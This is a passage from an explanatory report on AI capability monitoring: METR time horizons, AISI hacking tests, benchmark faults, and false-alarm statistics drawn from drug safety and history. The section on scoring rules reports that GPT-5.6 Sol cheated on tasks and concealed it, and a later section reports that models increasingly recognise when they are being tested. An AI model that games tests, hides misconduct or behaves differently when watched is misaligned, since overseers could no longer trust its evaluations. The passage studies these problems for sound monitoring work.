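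In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take humans 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates became tighter, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the upper end of the 95% range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

The improvement lasted a few weeks. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. With a doubling time of four months, the two ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart. The estimate was also twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical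 accident. Also in February, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report. On 8 May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A monitoring body can check whether its task suite is nearing its ceiling by removing the few longest tasks and refitting the curve. If the estimated horizon changes a lot, it depends heavily on those tasks, and the next model will probably exceed what the suite can measure.

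AISI had a similar surprise with a hacking test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours and a cost of $168. The test went from too hard to too easy within a generation of models, so it showed a large jump in ability but couldn't measure its size. AISI treats the results as a minimum.

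METR has since moved to longer and less tidy tasks. METR (2026) had ten business days to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and used only five tasks. These included a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a conceptual reasoning exercise. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warned in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

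Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes some of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR still saw improvement in designing evaluations, rating recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

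Open-ended tasks leave more room for scores to rise, but people have to judge the work because a program cannot. Human judging is slower, and honest judges can disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite and got three very different time horizons, depending on how it treated the model's cheating attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

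| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable scale |

If horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half. A law requiring action at a 24-hour horizon would have applied to this model under two of the rules but not under METR's standard one.

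METR's standard rule counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, because the model hasn't done the work. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. Leaving these attempts out avoids having to guess whether it could have, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which explains the enormous range. Counting the attempts as successes makes sense only for someone who wants to know whether a model gets the result by any means.

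METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That may well be right, but relying on the trend is partly circular, because people use time horizons to check whether the trend still holds.

To check how much the choice of rule matters, a monitoring body can compute the result under every rule that a reasonable person might defend and publish all the results, as METR did. The choice hardly matters if the results agree, but if they are far apart, the indicator reflects the rule as well as ability. The body should also choose its main rule before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the answer it prefers.

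Scoring matters even when no agent cheats. METR found in other work that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program runs automatic checks. Code can pass every check and still be too untidy for a colleague to use. Both scores are legitimate, but only the human judgement reflects how much of the work somebody would have to redo.

### Faulty and leaked tests

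SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software developers had screened an older benchmark for faulty problems. AI companies widely used the new set to compare their models.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the problems, which it chose because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had checks that reject correct solutions. A check might demand a function name that the problem never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

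The audit found bad checks in about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that always wrote correct code might therefore score only 84%, while one that remembered the original programmers' solutions could score higher. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may reflect better memory more than better programming. Bad checks lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the two faults partly cancel out, and a plausible total is no evidence that a test is sound. The problems outside the audit probably have fewer faults, because models usually solved them.

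A monitoring body needs people who can solve the problems themselves to find bad checks. They should start with the problems that strong models keep failing, because OpenAI found faults there that the developers' screening had missed. To detect a leak, the body can write new problems of the same kind and difficulty and compare models' scores on the old and new ones. A model that does much better on the old problems has probably seen them.

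METR's own suite needed similar repairs. The January revision affected 40% of the original 170 tasks, removing 15 and changing the description, the human time or both for another 53. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests a freely downloadable model on them, it uses only hosting companies that don't retain the data.

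OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, instead. That set also needs auditing, because harder problems leave more room for disagreement about what counts as a correct solution.

### When the observed party adapts

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once an authority relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the usual wording of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An indicator is informative because it normally moves with something people care about. Once a reward depends on the indicator, people look for ways to move it without changing the thing it tracks.

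American regulators tested diesel cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test and weakened the emission controls at other times. On the road, some cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in normal driving. In 2013 they put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The engineers published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to regulators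 in September 2015. About 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory's instruments had been accurate, so calibrating them would not have exposed the problem. A second measurement under normal use exposed it. In 2017 the European Union began to require road tests of new car models in addition to laboratory tests.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Most AI tests use such tasks for the same reason, so training may raise test scores faster than it raises performance on work that is harder to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is happening, and that the gap between forecasts from METR's chart and the real research done inside AI companies is growing. OpenAI's *Research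 acceleration* gives some support, reporting that the company's agents had a success rate of only 46% on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. But messier tasks could also lower every model's score by a similar amount, which would lower the trend without changing its speed. A low success rate in a single month fits both explanations, so somebody has to track the same kind of real work for years to tell which is right.

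Unlike an exhaust pipe, an AI model may notice that it is being tested, and models increasingly do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model, as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. Visible signs therefore set only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test.

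Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being tested. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with visible misconduct such as cheating and concealing it. METR took some comfort from how visible the misconduct was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have caught anything worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer.

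To check whether tests of an AI model reflect its conduct in ordinary use, a monitoring body can compare how often the model breaks its instructions in tests with how often the developer's logs record it doing so at work. OpenAI found incidents by monitoring its own staff's use, and shared them with METR. The comparison requires access to internal systems, and METR thinks the usual tests before release cannot settle the question.

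### Maintaining the instruments

A monitoring body needs a routine for these repairs, because it will otherwise begin them only after the readings have failed. The first item is a spare set of harder tests that nobody outside has seen. Its builders have to start early, and the alarm formula can tell them when. If a suite is reliable up to 16 hours, horizons double every four months and a new suite takes five months to build, work must begin when the best model reaches this level:

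16 × 2^(−5/4) ≈ 6.7 hours

A single model raised METR's highest reading from about 6 hours in early February 2026 to about 12 hours by the end of the month, jumping past the starting point. A body that waits for the formula's signal can easily be late, so the spare set should already exist. More than six months passed between METR's notice about the 16-hour limit and the November results on longer tasks, long enough for a horizon that doubles every four months to triple.

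The old tests have to keep running for a while after the new ones are introduced. In January 2026, METR measured 14 models on both its old suite and its new one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Without the overlap, a reader might have mistaken the faster trend for a real acceleration of AI. The overlap has to include both weak and strong models, because the old models' horizons fell while the new ones' rose, and no single conversion factor could have accounted for both changes.

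The software that runs the tests needs the same treatment. METR changed it at the same time as the tasks. In a separate comparison on the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences were well within the error ranges, and METR found that the software change explained relatively little of the overall shift.

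Developers sometimes withdraw old models, which makes it impossible to measure the same models on both an old test suite and a new one. METR had measured time horizons for 33 models on its old suite but re-measured fewer than half on the new one, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. A monitoring body could ask developers to keep a few old models available to it as fixed points of comparison.

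Independent replication reveals errors that the people who built the instrument have stopped noticing. METR publishes its data and analysis code, and at least two outsiders have used them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40. Some of the measured growth in that period may therefore reflect the scale more than improvement in the models.

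*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead examines the human times, which METR treats as exact. Including their uncertainty widens the error ranges of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon too and leaves the growth rate the same.

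That is a good result for warning purposes, because the doubling time appears as an exponent in the alarm formula. But ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that he couldn't test for. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart suggests. He has asked METR for the data.

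The last part of the routine is publishing error ranges, which matter most to whoever sets an alarm. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate. A cautious body would use 5.5 as *m* in the formula and sound the alarm at a reading 5.5 times lower. A range can still be too narrow, as ErnestScribbler's result shows, because it includes only the errors that somebody thought to calculate.

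All this takes staff and money. One METR evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but with setup, breakdowns and human review of suspected cheating, it takes at least one to two weeks. METR warns that it may skip some models, and its 2026 list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Timing people on long tasks takes even longer. Thirty new 16-hour tasks, with three successful attempts at each, would need 1,440 hours of skilled work, or about 36 weeks for one full-time specialist, not counting failed attempts or writing the tasks.

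Keeping test problems secret also makes results harder to replicate. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but this also meant the problems could end up in training data. A monitoring body can reduce this conflict by publishing scores and the times humans took, keeping the tasks private while they are in use, and releasing each one when it is retired. It would still need to let a few outside auditors read the private tasks, because scores alone can't show that a correct answer was marked wrong.

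## Telling a real warning from a false alarm

Even a monitoring body with sound instruments will often warn of dangers that don't exist. How often it does so depends largely on how rare real dangers are.

Suppose a body examines 100 suspected dangers, of which 2 are real. Its screen, a quick test that picks out cases for closer study, catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 real dangers and 9.8 of the 98 others. About five in six of its alarms are therefore false, even though most people would call the screen 90% accurate.

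The share of real dangers among the suspects is the base rate. With b for the base rate, s for the share of real dangers that the screen catches and f for the share of harmless cases that it flags, the chance that an alarm is true is:

P(real, given an alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here, 16% of the alarms are true. If 10 of the 100 suspected dangers were real, half of the same screen's alarms would be true. Catching every real danger would raise the 16% only to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 27%. A second test helps more. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, both tests flag about 2.6 of the suspected dangers, and 62% of those are real. But requiring both tests to flag a danger means missing 19% of the real ones instead of 10%.

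People easily confuse the chance of an alarm when there is no danger with the chance of no danger when there is an alarm. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a Californian criminal case in which an expert put the chance that a random person would match the victim's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. If one innocent person in a million fits a description and five million people live in the area, about five innocent people fit it in addition to the culprit, so a match alone gives only a one-in-six chance of guilt.

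### When a small chance is enough

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avert if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when:

p > C/L

If acting costs a fiftieth of the loss it would avert, it is worth acting on any alarm with at least a 2% chance of being true. The alarms in the example have a 16% chance, so the body should act on all of them. With C at 1 and L at 50, acting on 11.6 alarms costs 11.6 and averts losses of 90.

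This doesn't justify unlimited false alarms. Suppose the body loosens its screen so that it catches 99% of real dangers and flags 30% of the others. It raises about 20 more alarms, but they include only 0.18 real dangers. Each extra alarm has a 0.9% chance of being true, which is below 2%, so the stricter screen is better.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 had a cost-to-loss ratio close to this one. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give the economic cost of the two previous pandemics as $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, the campaign was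 worth its price once the probability of a pandemic reached 2 to 3.5%.

The epidemic never came. The authorities had vaccinated 40 million people when they suspended the campaign over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. Federal and local spending and the cost of more than 4,100 lawsuits came to roughly $225 million. At that price, the threshold would have been 3 to 6%, not counting the deaths.

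Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. A false alarm doesn't prove that acting on it was a mistake, because p has to come from what people knew at the time. But one adviser suggested an option between vaccinating everybody and doing nothing, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others reportedly dismissed this during a break because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began. Still, the committee never properly discussed the option, and two later studies, one on six British volunteers and one on monkeys, suggested that the virus was mild.

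False alarms also reduce trust. The press condemned the campaign as incompetent and wasteful. Suppose each false alarm leads 5% of those still listening to stop. After ten false alarms, 60% remain, so a true warning can avert only 60% of the loss, and the rule's threshold rises from 2% to 3.3%. A body can limit the damage by announcing beforehand what share of its alarms it expects to be true, such as one in six, which gives readers a fair standard for judging it.

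The rule has other limits. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, warn that tolerating false positives protects people only if the response doesn't take significant resources from other needs or create significant new risks. The benefit also depends on whether the people who set standards quietly correct for cautious estimates. And when L is enormous, as with human extinction, the rule implies acting even on a tiny p that nobody can estimate. The decision then depends on whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion, so the argument has to be about the evidence for p.

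### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation say that governments often act against dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency, as part of a review mostly about warnings that governments ignored. They searched publications and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and reports.

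They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected danger was absent. Their list divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
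| Removing one risk might create another | 6 | Nitrites in preserved meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three genuine cases are the American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long refusal to approve irradiated food, and the extra maize planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that returned but did much less harm than expected.

The result shows that few of the critics' examples hold up. Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints, so their result doesn't show that 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken. Estimating how often regulators err would require starting from a list of regulations. If 16 of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on those 16, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

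*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) responded to the original study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox welcomed the idea but objected that the study used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real". A case had to meet a strict standard of evidence to count as a false alarm, but the standard for counting as a danger is less clear.

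The definition is also too narrow for a monitoring body, which can raise a false alarm without any regulator acting on it. Hansen and Tickner exclude the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism because no government restricted the vaccine. But parents reacted, and vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false positives is misplaced goes further than their evidence. Their better-supported advice is to review precautionary measures regularly and change them as knowledge improves.

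### How drug safety finds signals

Drug regulators deal with the base-rate problem every day. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and analysts look for combinations of drug and reaction that appear unusually often. The reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate its risk from them. Instead, they compare the mix of reactions reported for one drug with the mix reported for all the others.

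| | Reports of the reaction | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 39,800 | 40,000 |

The reaction makes up 3% of reports on the drug and 0.5% of reports on the others. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(30/1,000) / (200/40,000) = 6

*A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* lists the usual cut-offs: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and here it is over 100. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives another rule, requiring at least three or five reports and a 95% range for the ratio entirely above 1. In this example the range is 4.1 to 8.8, so the combination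 counts as a signal under both rules.

A database with 1,000 drugs and 1,000 reactions contains a million possible drug-reaction pairs. If chance pushed 1% of them over the threshold for a signal, analysts would face 10,000 false signals. That is why the study of anti-MRSA drugs also applied a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises regulators to define, where possible, objective criteria for choosing which pairs to investigate. This makes it harder for an analyst to pick whichever pair looks alarming.

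The ratio can also hide a danger, because it depends on reports about other drugs. If the reaction in the table is a heart attack, and publicity about another drug brings in 2,000 extra heart attack reports, the comparison figure rises from 0.5% to 5.2%. The ratio for the first drug falls from 6 to below 0.6, although nothing about that drug has changed.

A high ratio only starts an investigation. EMA staff first check whether a potential signal deserves attention, and a committee of experts then ranks and assesses the confirmed ones. If the drug probably causes the reaction, the patient's leaflet and the prescriber's instructions usually get a new warning. According to a summary by NIHS, Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences, EMA reviewed 1,254 potential signals in 2024, and the committee assessed 71 confirmed ones, 39 from EMA and 32 from member states. EMA therefore confirmed about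 3% of the signals it reviewed. Of the 71 confirmed signals, 32 led to changes in the product information and 14 led only to routine monitoring.

The yield was similar in the committee's first six years, when the system produced 26,000 potential signals and 453 recommendations, according to Citeline, a news service for the drug industry. One recommendation for every 57 signals is an acceptable yield because the first response to a signal takes an expert only a few hours, a small burden compared with the harm from a dangerous medicine. Reviewers may also discard a true signal because the leaflet already mentions the reaction. An EMA study found that statistical screening, used alongside clinical trials and other routine checks, detects problems earlier, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

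### Rofecoxib

Screening voluntary reports can miss serious harms, such as those of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. Regulators approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed when rofecoxib's heart attack risk became detectable. The World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports received its first report of a heart attack linked to the drug in the last quarter of 2003. The drug crossed the threshold for a signal a year later, after it had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually held, 93% described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that nobody reported until the danger was public.

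Voluntary reports work best for rare and strange reactions, because someone has to suspect the drug before reporting it to the regulator. Heart attacks are common, and even more common in people with the joint diseases that rofecoxib treats, so a doctor whose elderly patient has one rarely suspects the painkiller.

Patient records are kept whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. Patadia and colleagues searched health databases covering over 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, patients taking rofecoxib had 4.5 times the usual rate of heart attacks. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search of British records for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. One method compared 3,218 patients who had one of these events with similar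 patients who had not. The other compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before the event with their own use in earlier months, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people.

| Evidence | When it showed a raised risk |
|---|---|
| Merck's trial against naproxen | June 2000 |
| European patient records | Third quarter of 2000, or 2001 allowing for delays in access |
| British records, each patient compared with their own past | Two years after launch, in 2001 |
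| British records, patients compared with others | Three years after launch, in 2002 |
| Voluntary reports worldwide | Last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal |

The early estimates from patient records were much too high. The European figure later settled at around 2. The first significant British result was a 3.9-fold risk, with a range of 1.9 to 8.3, while the same method gave 1.8 over the whole period. This is common with alarms, because chance often inflates a reading that had barely enough data to cross a threshold. A monitoring body should expect the second reading to be lower and shouldn't treat the fall as proof that there was no danger.

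Both studies also had the benefit of hindsight, because their researchers knew which drug and which reaction to examine. Analysts in 2000 would have had to screen thousands of combinations of drug and reaction, and would have found many false signals alongside this one. Patadia and colleagues caution that their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users of the drug.

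The first warning came from a clinical trial rather than a database. Merck's trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, and *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the investigators suggested naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents. Only a trial against a placebo could settle the question. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the US Food and Drug Administration to request further safety tests, but the agency required only precautions on the label. Sales ended in 2004 because of a placebo comparison in a trial that Merck was running to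 see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiply the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in that last trial by more than 80 million users. The true figure is probably lower, because many users took the drug for far less time than the trial's patients, and the risk in the team's British data was raised only after three months of continuous use. Even a tenth as many events would have justified the cost of an earlier trial many times over.

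### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Some systems change suddenly after years of apparent stability. A lake can stay clear while fertiliser washes into it and then turn green within a season. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that statistical warning signs may appear before such changes.

Imagine a ball in a bowl. When somebody nudges it, it rolls back to the bottom. If the bowl slowly flattens, the ball returns more slowly and wanders further, until a nudge that once did nothing sends it over the edge. In the data, each reading begins to resemble the one before it more closely (rising autocorrelation), and the readings spread more widely (rising variance). A simple model of the distance x from the resting point is:

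x(t + 1) = φ x(t) + random shock

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next reading, and it equals the autocorrelation between neighbouring readings. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of x is σ²/(1 − φ²). As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of x roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger. At φ = 1, the system no longer recovers from disturbances.

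Researchers have often tested these signs on historical collapses, such as sudden changes in past climates. Boettiger and Hastings found an error in this practice. A system can also collapse by chance, through an unlucky run of shocks, without any flattening of the bowl. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. Its environment never changed, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings then examined only those 266, as a historian would, looking at up to 500 readings before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these populations than in the simulations as a whole.

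Anyone who collects past collapses and checks whether the warning signs came first will overrate the signs, because collapses that happen by chance produce them too. A population can cross the critical size by chance only if several shocks in a row push it the same way. Such a run makes each reading closer to the one before and widens the overall spread, which is what the warning signs measure. The signs were useless as forecasts in these cases, because the population was still being pulled strongly back towards its normal size. Cutting off the last stretch of data doesn't solve this, since nobody knows where the run of shocks begins and the cut may remove a genuine signal.

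Boettiger and Hastings had more success fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point. It gave no false warnings for the 266 collapses, though they don't claim it is immune to the error. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because researchers can repeat them and count the cases where nothing happened. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), concedes that purely random collapses may never be detectable in advance. It also supports choosing warning signs by weighing the consequences of errors, as the cost-loss rule does.

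A fast-changing technology rarely produces enough data for these methods. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, an estimate from 20 readings is typically off by about 0.2, which could hide a large change or make one appear where there is none. With 500 readings, the typical error falls to about 0.04, but collecting that many monthly readings would take almost 42 years. The methods also assume that the system fluctuates around a resting point, whereas AI capabilities have been growing exponentially. If a quantity doubles and its random fluctuations stay at 10% of its level, its variance quadruples even if no tipping point is near. The methods would suit an older system that the technology disturbs, such as an electricity grid that operators have measured every second for years.

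### Pearl Harbor and the benefit of hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined a similar problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American codebreakers had read a good deal of Japan's diplomatic traffic. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which warships lay in each. After the attack, the request looked like obvious preparation for it.

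Wohlstetter used "signals" to mean clues that point to a particular danger, and "noise" to mean everything that competes with them. The noise in 1941 included requests from Tokyo about ships in ports other than Pearl Harbor, and evidence that Japan might attack the Philippines, British Malaya or the Soviet Union. Much of that evidence was sound, since Japan did attack the Philippines and Malaya. She concluded that the United States failed to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor because the relevant clues lay among too many irrelevant ones.

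A clue is only as useful as the difference between how often it appears before an attack and at other times. Suppose an analyst gave an attack on Hawaii a 2% chance, and thought the Honolulu request was three times as likely if Japan was planning one as if it was not. The request would raise the probability to just under 6%. Under the cost-loss rule, that could justify extra patrol flights, but it would hardly have convinced anyone that an attack was coming.

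The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter, arguing that the United States never possessed intelligence that pointed to an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, better analysis would not have helped much, and the United States needed to collect more intelligence, for instance through the reconnaissance that Grabo thought could have found the Japanese fleet.

People who study only disasters repeat the error Boettiger and Hastings found, because they see the clues that preceded a disaster and miss the same clues in years when nothing happened. A monitoring body can guard against this by recording every suspicious sign, including those that led nowhere. After a few years it can check how often each kind of sign was followed by trouble. When a sign appears, the body should also write down what else could explain it and what evidence would decide between the explanations. That would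 have helped with rofecoxib, where an untested explanation for a troubling result persisted for four years.

### A break in a trend

In 2026, AISI had to tell a real warning from a false alarm before the outcome was known. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, an approach similar to METR's time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

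The length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. For a response that takes 12 months, the alarm level therefore falls from 35% to 17% of the level at which harm begins. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But AISI fitted its trends to only a few models, and to even fewer for the earlier estimate, so part of the change from 8 to 4.7 months may reflect better data instead of faster progress.

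Two models above the trend line have at least two possible explanations. Task length may have jumped once and then kept growing at the old rate, or its growth may have sped up. Suppose the new models are three times above the 4.7-month trend. After a single jump, later models would stay three times above it. If the doubling time had instead fallen to 3 months, later models would be five times above the trend after half a year and eight times after a year. If each reading could be wrong by a factor of two, half a year would not be enough to tell the explanations apart, but a year might be. By then, at the faster rate, task length would have grown 16-fold.

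AISI also had trouble measuring the size of the jump. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The limit makes the models look weaker than they are, so the results are more likely to understate their abilities than to overstate them. But most of the human times are experts' estimates, and a different set of long tasks could have been harder.

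Other measurements broadly agree. AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time for software tasks has been 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested AI hacking skills with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These results aren't fully independent, because all three groups use the same kind of measure and any fault in it would affect them all.

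AISI concluded that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own is doubling within months, not years, and that this holds across the models, methods and outside data it examined. It declined to say whether the two models marked a new trend, how fast progress would continue, when AI would reach any particular level, or how well the models would do against defended real-world systems. Its simulated networks had no active defenders. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy test, which shows that the skills kept improving, but one test is not enough to estimate a doubling time.

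AISI advised organisations to invest in basic security now. It could give this advice without knowing whether the doubling time was 8, 4.7 or 3 months, because basic security is sensible at any of those rates and costs little compared with a serious break-in. A government considering a more expensive step, such as restricting who may use the models, would need a higher probability of harm to justify it, and would have to decide how much longer it could safely wait for stronger evidence.

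## Tying a warning to a decision

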